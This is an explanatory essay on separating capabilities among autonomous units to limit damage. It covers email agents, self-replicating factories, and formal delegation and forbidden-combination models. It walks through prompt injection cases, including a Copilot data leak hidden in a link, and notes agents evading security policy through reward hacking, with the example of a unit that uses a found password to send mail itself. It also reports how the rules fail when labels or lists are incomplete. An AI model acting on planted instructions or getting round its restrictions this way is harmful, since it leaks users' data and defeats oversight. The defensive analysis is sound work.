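# Capability separation among autonomous units as a limit on the damage from failures

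## What it means to separate capabilities, and what a blast radius is

Capability separation means dividing the abilities and permissions a job needs among several autonomous units, with no unit holding them all, so that no single unit can do too much harm. A unit is a robot, a program or an AI agent that acts on its own within a larger system. The simpler alternative is a single end-to-end agent that takes in the information, decides and acts, and holds all the permissions the job needs.

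An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling software tools. An agent that handles an employee's email might have two tools, one that opens any message in the mailbox and one that sends a message to any address. A stranger could send the employee an email that asks an ordinary question about delivery times and then, near the bottom, asks the agent to find the latest messages about salaries and forward them to an outside address. If the model treats that line as a request from the employee, nothing else prevents the leak, because the agent can both read the salary messages and send them.

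The job can instead be split between two agents. A reader opens the mailbox and summarises what needs an answer, but it has no tool for sending. A sender writes and sends the replies from that summary alone, without access to the mailbox. The stranger's line still reaches the reader and may mislead it. But the salary messages would get out only if the reader copied them into its summary along with the outside address, and the sender then acted on that odd summary.

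In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Such attacks have worked on real products. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt, searched for sensitive information, encoded it and put it in a harmless-looking link. Copilot needed no tool for sending data, because the user sent it by clicking the link.

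### Authority and blast radius

Authority is what a unit can bring about, directly or through others, given its permissions and connections. It differs from skill. The reader might run on the best language model available and still have very little authority, because it can only produce a summary. A ten-line script that deletes every file older than a month has a great deal of authority despite having almost no skill. The two aren't wholly independent, since a more skilful unit may discover uses for its permissions that nobody foresaw.

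Authority includes what a program can do through others. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish it from permission using two programs, Alice and Bob. Only Alice has permission to read a system file, but if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob also has authority to read the file. Karp (2026) gives an example that involves changing data, in a mailing-list exchange about the two terms. A program with permission to call a service has authority over a database if the service updates that database on request.

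By this standard, the reader in the email example has some authority over outgoing mail even though it has no permission to send, because the sender acts on what the reader writes.

The blast radius of a unit is everything it can harm if it fails or if somebody takes it over. It depends on the unit's authority, so a list of permissions can understate it. For the single assistant, it covers every message in the mailbox and everyone who might receive mail in the employee's name. The reader can omit or distort an urgent message, or expose private mail by copying it into the summary. It can also harm outsiders to the extent that the sender acts on what it writes. The sender's blast radius is smaller than the single assistant's because it has no mailbox to leak, but a malfunctioning sender can still send a thousand offensive messages to customers, as the single assistant could.

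A blast radius is the most damage a failure can do, however likely or unlikely that damage is. The likelihood of a successful attack is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An assistant that resists 99 attacks in 100 has an attack success rate of 1 per cent, but the one attack that succeeds still gives the attacker the whole mailbox. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Christodorescu and colleagues raise the same concern about any safeguard that relies on a language model's judgement. Such a safeguard may refuse correctly 99 per cent of the time, but attackers will look for the cases where it fails. This explains the interest in designs that limit what an attacker gains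 from a successful attack.

Capability separation uses "capability" in its everyday sense, an ability to do something. The word also has a technical meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that the program presenting it may use the object named on it. Such tickets are one way to enforce capability separation, but not the only way.

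### Least privilege and separation of duty

Least privilege, one of two older computer security rules behind the design, gives each unit only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in 1975. They expected it to limit the damage from accidents and to shorten the search for the program at fault, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

Ordinary software routinely breaks the rule. Miller and Shapiro use the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its own window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a game. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of the user's authority and could have searched the user's email without breaking any rule of the system. They also point out that the minimum authority a program needs depends on how it is given its job. A copying program that receives two file names as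 text needs access to all the user's files to look up the names, but if it receives two files already open, it needs access only to those two. Mail can be handled the same way. If a simple program passes the reader one message at a time, the reader never has access to the rest of the mailbox.

Miller and Shapiro ask whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. The email example supports their view. Taking away the reader's sending tool satisfies least permission, but if the sender follows every instruction in the summary, the reader still has far more authority than it needs for summarising.

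Separation of duty is the rule that a sensitive action needs two or more distinct parties. David Clark and David Wilson set it out for commercial computer systems in 1987. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended something similar, a lock that needs two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception can open it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, the bank's system can't pay the client at all. If the handler has direct access, the handler can pay alone. If the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve one, the client can still be paid, but only when both act.

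Least privilege limits how much one unit holds, while separation of duty governs how many parties an action takes. If the employee wants only a daily digest from the email assistant, least privilege removes the sending tool. If the job is to answer mail, a single agent needs both tools and can hold both under that rule. Separation of duty would still require somebody else, perhaps the employee, to release each reply before it went out, however few permissions the drafting agent had. A system can also follow separation of duty while ignoring least privilege, as when two agents must both approve every email but each has full access to the company's files.

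Splitting the reader from the sender applies least privilege to two smaller jobs and makes some outcomes require both units. For example, private mail reaches a stranger only if both units take part, but the sender alone can send an insulting reply. Whether a system is separated therefore depends on the outcome, which is why Chen and colleagues measure authority one outcome at a time.

Either rule needs to be enforced. Telling the reader not to send mail doesn't separate capabilities if the reader has the password to the mail server. The rule is usually enforced by an enforcement layer, which is software or hardware outside a unit that blocks actions the unit has no permission to take. On an Android phone, the operating system does this for files by letting each app read and write only its own area of storage. For the reader, the enforcement layer could be a mail server that rejects every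 request to send from the reader's account.

### One set of permissions for every task

AI agents mostly don't follow least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whatever its current task. They imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track work on their code. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but would block access to the rest of GitLab and the rest of the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which only requires reading it.

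An agent that uses one set of permissions for every request must always hold the permissions its most demanding task needs. A hidden instruction that arrives while the agent is only summarising can then trigger its sending tool.

The rule is harder to follow for agents than for older software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in a sentence from a user who may know nothing about security, and a person or program has to work out the permissions from that sentence. If the task changes midway, the system can wipe the agent's working text, which is safe but loses what the agent has gathered, or it can choose new permissions while the text still contains untrusted material. In documentation quoted by Christodorescu and colleagues, OpenAI leaves choosing permissions to users and advises them to enable only the connectors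 the current task needs.

Splitting the job avoids part of the difficulty, because a unit that reads but never sends has a short, fixed list of permissions, much like a phone app, whatever the employee asks for.

### Error, takeover and unauthorised means

Separation might contain three kinds of failure, and there is no reason to expect it to do equally well against each.

Some failures are honest errors, with no attacker involved. The reader may mistake 3 April for 4 March, or the sender may pick the wrong one of two customers with the same surname. Splitting the work between them limits the damage a confused unit can do. It also removes a check, because a single assistant could reread the original message, but the sender has no access to it and will repeat the reader's wrong date in a well-formed reply.

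In a takeover, an attacker steers the unit, by prompt injection or by an older means such as a stolen password. Unlike an honest error, an attacker adapts, so somebody who controls the reader will try to make it write summaries that influence what the sender does. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey studies in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others during ordinary coordination, and they warn that collaboration without isolation can amplify a failure. Training the sender to ignore instructions in the summary would help only partly, because agents need to follow some of what they read, such as a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues also argue that even an agent that obeys no planted instruction must produce output that reflects the data it acts on.

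Much therefore depends on the form of the summary. If it is free text, the attacker can in effect write to the sender through the reader. If the system accepts only a message number and a choice among ten standard replies, the summary has very little room for salary figures. Experiments can measure how much such a split lowers the attack success rate.

A unit can also pursue its task by unauthorised means even if nobody has attacked it and it has understood the request. Suppose the employee wants a supplier to have an answer today, and the reader finds the mail server's password in an old message, logs in and sends the reply itself. Christodorescu and colleagues note that AI agents may try to evade a security policy because they are prone to reward hacking, which means achieving a measured goal in ways its designers did not intend. Such a unit may probe its restrictions much as an attacker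 would. In a separated design, the other units are working toward the same goal, so the sender may take the reader's request to skip a check as part of the job, even if nobody deceives it.

### Specialised units and duplicated units

A system can have many specialised units and very little separation, because units with different jobs may all have the same permissions. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a Plan configuration for planning and a Build configuration for doing the work. Plan blocks the ordinary file-editing tool, but Chen and colleagues point out that it keeps the command line, which can change the same files, and that it can hand work to other agents that edit them directly. An email "reader" and "sender" that both log in to the same full-access account would also be specialised with very little separation.

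Redundancy means having several units that can do the same job. A second full assistant can keep handling mail when the first one crashes, but either can leak the mailbox alone, and an attacker now has two targets. This is authority replication, which adds a unit that can do alone what another unit already could and so does not separate any capabilities. Redundant units do restrain one another if the system acts only when they agree, but they can still suffer common-cause failure, where one cause makes several units fail together. Two agents that run on the same language model may well be deceived by the same sentence, whether they are duplicates or one reads mail and the other sends it.

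Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how it compares with a single end-to-end agent that holds every capability and does the same job. Part of that comparison is whether separation reduces the damage when a unit makes an honest error, is taken over by an attacker or goes around its restrictions. It could reduce the damage from takeover but not from error. The split also has drawbacks when nothing fails: the sender answers customers whose letters it has never seen, and the company pays for two agents and for the time one spends waiting on the other.

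## Engineering analysis: separating extraction, transport and replication in self-replicating machines

Much of the early case for separation comes from work on self-replicating machines, which nobody has built. Such a machine would make copies of itself, which would make further copies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic in the late 1940s, and later engineers proposed using these machines to industrialise the Moon or to build products molecule by molecule. Their appeal is that they could multiply exponentially from a small start, but a machine able to supply and copy itself without help might go on doing so after its owners want it to stop.

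The American engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* spread the worry that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust, a scenario that became known as grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs to build a machine that could replicate out of control, because a highly productive factory doesn't require one.

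### Why a factory need not be able to run away

Phoenix and Drexler begin with what a single device would have to do for runaway replication: gather raw material, refine it, move to fresh supplies, carry a description of itself, and fabricate a copy from that description. Bacteria do all of this. A machine that lacks any one of the five abilities eventually stops. Without mobility, it uses up the material within reach. Without refining equipment, it can't build anything from ore, even if the ore contains every element it needs.

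Their next premise is that efficient manufacturing does not need such a device. A factory gets refined feedstock by delivery, power from a cable and instructions from a computer that someone controls. Foraging equipment would add weight and complexity without adding output. Jacobstein (2006) takes the same view in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, which he wrote for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler helped to found. The guidelines favour specialised tools that work only as parts of a factory.

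If both premises hold, designers can leave out one or more of the five abilities without losing anything useful, and the equipment they build can't run away by accident. This doesn't depend on the equipment working correctly. A factory with badly faulty software still can't dig for ore if it has no digging tools, just as the email reader in the earlier example can't send email without a sending tool.

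The list of requirements is more secure than the efficiency claim, because it is mostly a matter of physics and only one requirement has to be missing for the argument to hold. The efficiency claim is about economics, so it could be true in one industry and false in another, or true only for a while.

A machine can copy itself without being capable of runaway replication. Phoenix and Drexler call a manufacturing system "autoproductive" if it can make another like itself when given outside materials and outside control. One candidate is Drexler's design for a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) estimate that it could copy itself in about an hour, provided it can make all of its own components. At that rate, one factory would become more than 16 million in a day, but only if somebody kept delivering feedstock to all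 of them.

### Withholding the instructions or the parts

One of two well-developed ways to withhold an ability from a machine that copies itself is the broadcast architecture, in which the machine carries no plans. A central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step without any record of what they are building. Freitas and Merkle compare this with a living cell, where the nucleus holds the DNA and sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. The arrangement also makes each constructor smaller and lets the operator switch production quickly to something new. Freitas and Merkle call it "inherently safe" because the constructors can't function on their own, which is clearest when the computer is large and under direct human control.

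That safety is limited to the constructors themselves. The central computer controls every constructor that receives its signal, so a fault in the computer, or an attacker who takes it over, could misdirect all of them at once. An attacker might also imitate the signal. Jacobstein describes a version with encrypted instructions, which would make imitation harder but would not protect against a faulty or captured computer.

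The constructors also have to be simple, because a capable enough machine might recover the missing plans. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, cites designs by Richard Laing for a machine that copies itself by inspecting its own structure. Such a machine starts with almost no information about how it is put together, so removing the stored description would not stop it from copying itself.

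In the vitamin architecture, the machine depends on some part or substance that it can't make, much as people depend on vitamins in their food. The Foresight guidelines, in the version that Freitas and Merkle reprint, recommend fuels or "vitamins" that exist in no natural environment, and also recommend machines that need a broadcast signal to replicate.

Freitas and Merkle describe a design that uses both methods. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, going from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on until the surfaces are full. The arms need outside power and control signals, as well as parts from a separate lithographic process, the technique used to make computer chips. Although their number grows exponentially, they can't replicate away from the equipment that supplies them.

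*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) applies the vitamin idea to a spacecraft. The probe has a mass of less than 100 kg, excluding its stores, and is meant to mine asteroids and print its own mechanical parts. It can't make microchips, radios or solar cells, so the first probe carries spare sets from Earth and passes them to its copies. Borgue and Hein estimate that each copy would contain about 47 kg of locally made equipment and 23 kg of imported parts. Copying stops when the spare sets run out, so if the first probe left with ten, there could never be more than eleven probes, whatever went wrong with their software.

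Borgue and Hein made this choice for practical reasons. Machines that print electronics are large and heavy, so a small probe can't easily carry or copy them. Freitas and Gilbreath found a similar tradeoff in 1980, citing studies of space manufacturing in which 4 to 10 per cent of a system still had to come from Earth. In their own calculations, a lunar factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from modest amounts of soil, but getting the last few per cent would mean processing between ten and a thousand times as much. At this scale, the more practical design is also the safer one, as Phoenix and Drexler's second premise would suggest.

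In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled a lunar industry that expands for decades. Computer chips weigh very little, but the modelled industry grows so quickly that launching even the chips becomes too expensive. Metzger and colleagues therefore plan to make chips on the Moon, which would remove the one import that could have limited the expansion. An operator who relied on the industry's inability to make chips for safety would have to keep paying to import them, and the bill would rise each time the industry doubled in size.

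None of these designs has been built, and the numbers in the proposals come from calculation. Borgue and Hein describe self-replicating probes as still hypothetical, and the robotic self-replicators they review assemble copies from prefabricated parts. Those machines can't replicate out of control because they can't carry out most of the steps of replication. Nobody has tested whether a machine that can survive and copy itself outdoors stays contained when one of its abilities is removed.

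### Limiting the number of copies

A machine could also keep all five abilities but have a limit on how many generations can descend from it. Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, proposes a limit modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. According to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, each machine's memory would begin with a run of blank cells. The copying mechanism would skip the first cell, so each copy would have one fewer blank cell than its parent. Once no blank cells were left, the next copy would lose part of the instructions.

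This mechanism limits generations, which is a looser restriction than it may seem. Suppose the tail allows three generations of descendants, and every machine that can still copy itself makes one copy a month. After 12 months there would be

$$1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299$$

machines, where the terms count the original, its children, its grandchildren and its great-grandchildren. The total would keep rising, because the original can go on having children. A real ceiling needs a limit on the copies each machine makes as well. One of the expansion plans in Freitas and Gilbreath has both. Each factory builds three replicas and then turns to useful production, and after three generations the field holds $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ factories.

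A cap on copies is weaker than separation in one respect, because the machine can still do everything that runaway replication requires and only a counter stops it. If a copying error kept the tail from shrinking, the limit would disappear, and the faulty machine's descendants would inherit the fault. A copying error can't give an excavator to a machine that lacks one. The Foresight guidelines include built-in termination dates as one of several safeguards. Another is encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any replication error scrambles it, which would prevent a damaged machine from passing on a working variant.

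Ellery doubts that runaway replication is realistic. He told Universe Today that a self-replicating machine could spread like a virus, but only as far as it found resources. He sees the cap partly as a way to show the public that engineers are working on the problem.

### The effect of a fixed hauler

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on what each unit is allowed to build. A machine that mines ore, hauls it and copies itself once a month is this field's equivalent of a single end-to-end agent. One machine becomes two after a month, four after two months and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ after a year. Each can do alone whatever the original could, so this is also the simplest form of authority replication.

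Now split the job. A factory can copy itself but can't fetch anything, and a single hauler with an excavator brings enough material for one copy a month. After the first month there are two factories, but the hauler still brings material for only one more. After a year there are 13. If $F_t$ is the number of factories after $t$ months, and the hauler brings enough for $h$ copies a month, then

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \min(F_t, h).$$

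With $h = 1$, the number of factories grows linearly. With a hauler big enough for 100 copies a month, the factories double every month for seven months to reach 128, then increase by 100 a month to reach 628 at the end of the year. A fixed hauler always ends exponential growth, but an oversized one lets it continue for longer first.

Suppose instead that the factories may also build haulers and excavators. Assume that a hauler and its excavator together take as much material as a factory, and that each factory can turn one load a month into either a new factory or a hauler-excavator pair. If they keep the numbers of factories and pairs balanced, the total grows by about half every month once growth is under way.

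| Number of self-copying machines or factories | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One machine does everything | 64 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Separate factories, one fixed hauler | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| Separate factories that may build haulers | 10 | 106 | 13,655 |

Both separated systems use the same specialised units for the same jobs and differ only in whether a factory may build haulers and excavators. After two years, the system that allows this has 13,655 factories and the other has 25. Dividing the work slows growth even when factories may build these units, because half of the material goes into transport, but the growth is still exponential.

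The fixed hauler is a drawback for an owner who wants fast growth, because 13 factories do far less work than 4,096. It's also a single point of failure. If it breaks down and the factories aren't allowed to build a replacement, expansion stops until somebody sends one.

### Division of labour in a lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath describe a factory with the specialised units of this example. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Five paving robots melt the soil into a floor. Mining robots dig, haul and level the ground, and deliver soil to chemical plants that extract the useful elements. Other sections of the factory make parts and assemble them into machines. The mining robots can move soil, but they cannot process it or copy themselves.

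The team divided the work this way because specialised machines do it better. They designed the factory as a whole to build more of every machine in it, including the mining robots, and put a central computer in charge of them all. For runaway growth, the factory is therefore equivalent to the single machine that mines, hauls and copies itself. The study's growth table gives the same number, 4,096 factories after one year of setup and 12 annual doublings.

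Growth could be faster still if all the existing factories worked together on each new one, instead of each building its own replica, because new factories would start contributing sooner. In this case, the table gives 248,398 factories for the same date.

Metzger and colleagues spread the work of their lunar industry even further, across specialised machines at separate sites linked by transport, so that one laboratory could make the chips for every other site. They avoid the word "self-replicator" because no machine or site contains a complete set of the equipment, but the industry still grows exponentially. In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years becomes 156 tonnes. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes sent from Earth, the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes. An inspector who examined the machines one at a time would find none that could copy itself,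 and could wrongly conclude that the system could not grow out of control.

The factory would become a separated system if someone outside it kept control of something it needed. For example, Earth could supply every excavator or keep the factory's control computer. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss the remote computer as one way to run the factory, and also suggest a special radio signal from Earth that would cut the power to one factory or all of them. They expect cutting the power to be comparatively easy because a factory generates its power centrally, whereas an organism does so in every cell.

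Freitas and Gilbreath are less confident about restrictions inside the machine. A factory that repairs itself needs detailed knowledge of its own components and skill in handling them, so it might also be able to rewire a built-in rule. A similar problem affects what they call a "mule", a factory sold without some program or process that it needs to replicate. Buyers would have an incentive to restore the missing piece, and Freitas and Gilbreath predict a black market in "bootstrap kits". A missing ability therefore gives more protection the harder it is to restore, so leaving out a chip plant that could take years to build would protect more than leaving out a program that can be copied in a moment.

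### Self-replication as a measure of risk

An unsigned post from the Foresight Institute argues that self-replication is a poor measure of risk, which counts against a rule banning self-replicating machines. The post compares two desktop factories. One takes in canisters of acetylene, builds microscopic blocks from the molecules and assembles the blocks into products. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, which are supplied in cassettes. Both can make the same range of products, and both need their owner to buy supplies.

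The assembler does perhaps a tenth of what the full factory does, and it's simple enough that a designer could probably make it entirely out of blocks, which would let it copy itself. The full factory would need about 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. A ban on self-replication would therefore prohibit the assembler and permit the full factory, even though a hostile government trying to acquire the technology would gain far more from the full factory, which makes the blocks. The post concludes that self-replication is an essentially worthless criterion for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

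The example is convincing about abuse, but on accidents it supports Phoenix and Drexler more than it undermines them. The assembler is autoproductive in their sense, and it stops when the cassettes run out. Even an owner with both machines would have something like the fixed hauler, because the full factory can make assemblers and blocks but neither machine can make another full factory. The assemblers could multiply only as fast as one full factory supplied them. The example shows that judging a machine requires knowing what it needs from outside and who controls the supply, as well as whether it can copy itself.

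Leaving out the excavator prevents accidents because a malfunction is unlikely to supply one, but a weapon designer could add it deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler acknowledge that somebody could use advanced nanotechnology to build a runaway replicator on purpose, though they think it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. Jacobstein also warns that a determined and sophisticated group might succeed. Phoenix and Drexler were more concerned about other weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract military funding. A factory that can't move, forage or copy itself could still make such weapons in large numbers for whoever controls its instructions.

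## Formal analysis: what separation can guarantee and on what assumptions

Separation between software agents is rarely as complete as leaving the excavator off a machine, because the agents have to exchange messages to finish a job. Formal analysis can still show when splitting capabilities lowers the expected damage, and which outcomes an enforcement layer can rule out under certain assumptions.

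### Expected loss and largest loss

Suppose a job needs three powers, and misusing them would cost 10, 40 and 50. A single agent holds all three, fails with probability 0.02 and loses everything when it fails, so its expected loss is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. Now give each power to a separate unit that also fails with probability 0.02. The expected loss is

$$0.02 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 40 + 0.02 \times 50 = 2,$$

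exactly as before. The largest loss from one failure falls from 100 to 50, but the chance of losing something rises from 2 per cent to nearly 6, because there are now three units that can fail. A small firm that could survive a loss of 50 but not of 100 should still want the split. A company that runs thousands of such systems would care mostly about the average, which hasn't changed.

But the units needn't be equally likely to fail. Suppose only the unit with the power worth 10 handles material from strangers, and the other two each fail with probability 0.002. The expected loss is then $0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.38$.

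| Design | Chance of some loss | Expected loss | Largest loss from one failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 2.0% | 2.00 | 100 |
| Three units, all exposed | 5.9% | 2.00 | 50 |
| Three units, only the one worth 10 exposed | 2.4% | 0.38 | 50 |
| Three units, only the one worth 50 exposed | 2.4% | 1.10 | 50 |

Separation lowers the expected loss most when exposure and authority are in different units. Exposing the unit worth 50 instead of the unit worth 10 nearly triples the expected loss, even with the same number of units and the same failure rates.

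This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.002. The two sheltered units don't read strangers' messages, but they may read what the exposed unit writes. If an attacker who controls the exposed unit can use it to misdirect each of the others a quarter of the time, the expected loss rises from 0.38 to about 0.83. If the misdirection always works, the expected loss is about 2.18, slightly more than the single agent's, because the sheltered units can also fail on their own.

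### Harm that needs two units

Some harm happens only if two units both fail. For example, a bank might pay a claim only after one unit requests the payment and another approves it. If each unit fails to catch a false claim with probability 0.02 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, or once in 2,500 cases. A single agent with the same failure rate would pay a false claim once in 50 cases.

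Independence is a strong assumption, and reliability engineers have a standard way to relax it. The beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508, divides each unit's failures into an independent part and a part with a common cause that makes the whole group fail. If $p$ is the probability that a unit fails and $\beta$ is the share of its failures with a common cause, then for two units

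$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives $0.002 + 0.018^2$, or about 0.0023. Joint failure happens about once in 430 cases, nearly six times as often as under independence, and shared causes account for most of these failures. Making each unit more careful in its own work would barely help, since halving the independent failures lowers the result only from 0.0023 to 0.0021. Using two different models, or a person as the approver, could help more by lowering $\beta$, although only experiments can establish how much two language models' errors overlap.

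A deliberate attack can be worse than the formula suggests, because the attacker tries to make the second failure follow from the first.

### Narrowing permissions at each delegation

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, sets out a formal model for agents that hand work to other agents. Its proofs are short enough to follow by hand, but Muruaga has not checked them by machine.

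In the model, a person gives a task to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and passes parts of it to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each agent has a scope with four components: the resources it may touch ($R$), the types of action it may take ($A$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$), and the combinations of actions that the system forbids in one session ($X$). At each delegation, software outside the agents combines the parent's scope with the scope set for the sub-agent's role:

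$$R_{\text{sub}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{sub}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}},$$

and $A$ and $D$ narrow in the same way as $R$. The sub-agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it inherits every forbidden combination that appears in either. Suppose an orchestrator may read and send, in the mailbox and the calendar. It delegates to a summariser whose role allows reading and editing, in the mailbox and a shared drive. The summariser can then read the mailbox and do nothing else.

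Muruaga also gives each agent a damage budget. The operator scores every resource from 0 to 1, according to how many people or systems harm to it would affect, how hard the harm would be to undo and how sensitive the data is. If agent $i$ has a ceiling $c_i$ and has already used $u_i$ of it, its maximal blast radius is

$$BR_{\max}(i) = R_i \cap \{\,r : \text{blast}(r) \le c_i - u_i\,\},$$

which is the set of resources that the agent may touch and can still afford.

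The theorem on blast radius is that a sub-agent's maximal blast radius never contains anything outside its parent's. The proof takes three steps:

1. Narrowing can remove resources but can't add any, so everything in the sub-agent's scope is also in its parent's.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and the parent's past spending counts against it, so it has no more budget left than its parent.
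3. Any resource that the sub-agent may touch and can afford is therefore one that its parent may touch and can afford. The same reasoning applies at every later delegation.

The inherited spending is essential. Without it, an agent that had used up its budget could get a new one by delegating.

Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each agent's ceiling is 0.7 times its parent's. An orchestrator with a ceiling of 1 can reach any of the four resources. Its sub-agent, with a ceiling of 0.7, can reach only the calendar entry and the document. The next agent down has a ceiling of 0.49 and can reach either of the same two, but opening the document leaves it with 0.09, which is too little to reach any of the four.

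As this example shows, a lower ceiling doesn't always shrink the set of resources within reach. The theorem also doesn't require the ceiling to fall. Muruaga acknowledges that the bound may stay the same from one agent to the next, so authority replication, a chain of agents with identical full permissions and no separation, would satisfy it.

The theorem also does not limit the orchestrator, the agent at the top. A sub-agent can only receive permissions its parent already has, so the orchestrator must hold every permission that any of its sub-agents will need. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator therefore starts with the same permissions as one who takes over a single end-to-end agent. To avoid this, someone outside the chain would have to give the sub-agents their permissions directly.

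The definition also counts only what an agent may access directly. It resembles a definition from earlier work that *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation in language-model agents, reports, which counts all the resources a unit can access in a graph of permissions. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, both definitions measure permission and leave out part of authority. The theorem would still hold if the summariser wrote a summary that persuaded the orchestrator to delete a database. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing faults among many agents, models authority, which passes down a tree of delegations, separately from influence, which spreads sideways as agents use one another's outputs. Airlock's software therefore records which outputs fed into which tasks, and can put tasks on hold after an alert.

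### Forbidden combinations

Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't help when a job needs both reading and sending, because each permission is checked separately. The agent can read a confidential document and then email it to a customer, and every check will pass. Withdrawing either permission would stop the leak, but it would also stop harmless work that needs only that permission.

Muruaga instead forbids an agent from both reading confidential material and sending something outside in the same session, though it can do them in separate sessions. The enforcement layer keeps a history of the session, and once the agent has done one, the layer blocks the other. So an agent that has emailed a customer can't then open a confidential document, even though that order is usually harmless.

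The accompanying theorem assumes that every prohibited outcome requires both action types in at least one pair on the forbidden list. Under this assumption, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. Such a sequence would have to include both actions of a forbidden pair, but the enforcement layer would have blocked the later action because the earlier one was already in the history.

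Rules against pairs of actions aren't always enough. An agent could read a document, copy the text into another file and then send it through an internal message. Forbidding any two of those actions would make ordinary office work difficult, so Muruaga lets the operator forbid the three-step sequence.

Other designs apply similar rules earlier. In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), company policy forbids combining database access with external email or web requests, and the software removes the external permission from any set that contains both. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that checks the full set of tools in a session instead of pairs. If one tool's rules prohibit external transmission, the prohibition covers every other tool in that session.

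Splitting the job between agents doesn't remove the need for such rules. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden outcome separately may be able to reach it together. The proof uses only three elements, which could stand for reading, sending and leaking. Neither reading nor sending leads to a leak alone, but together they do. Spera calls the example intentionally minimal and accepts that security researchers have long known about the problem. Checking agents one by one therefore can't establish that the group is safe. Spera's test pools everything the members can do and looks for any combination that leads to a forbidden outcome. Spera works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

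Pooling makes the worst-case assumption that each agent can use everything the others have. That assumption doesn't hold for the email reader from the earlier example if its only output is a message number and a choice among ten standard replies. Even if an attacker controls the reader and receives the replies, each choice of reply reveals at most one decimal digit, so leaking a six-digit salary would take six replies. The pooled test gives the same result for this system as for a single assistant that has the whole mailbox and can write anything. Muruaga's session history has the same limitation, since it combines reading and sending even when different agents do them.

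The ban on the pair would therefore protect a single end-to-end agent just as well as a group. It would also prevent the email job, which involves reading and answering messages. Muruaga allows whoever starts the session to declare that the task needs both actions, which lifts the ban on that pair for the session, but the guarantee then no longer covers it. CaMeL, a system that tracks which data may flow where, is one attempt to keep both the job and the guarantee.

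### When the premises fail

Muruaga's guarantee against prohibited outcomes holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test attacks on agents that use tools, includes 544 that try to steal data. None of the 544 succeeded with Muruaga's full list, but 39.9 per cent did after Muruaga removed one forbidden pair.

The tools also need the right labels. In tests with another set of attacks, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past the rules because the labels classed two data-exporting tools as writing tools, so the ban on external sending after reading didn't apply to them.

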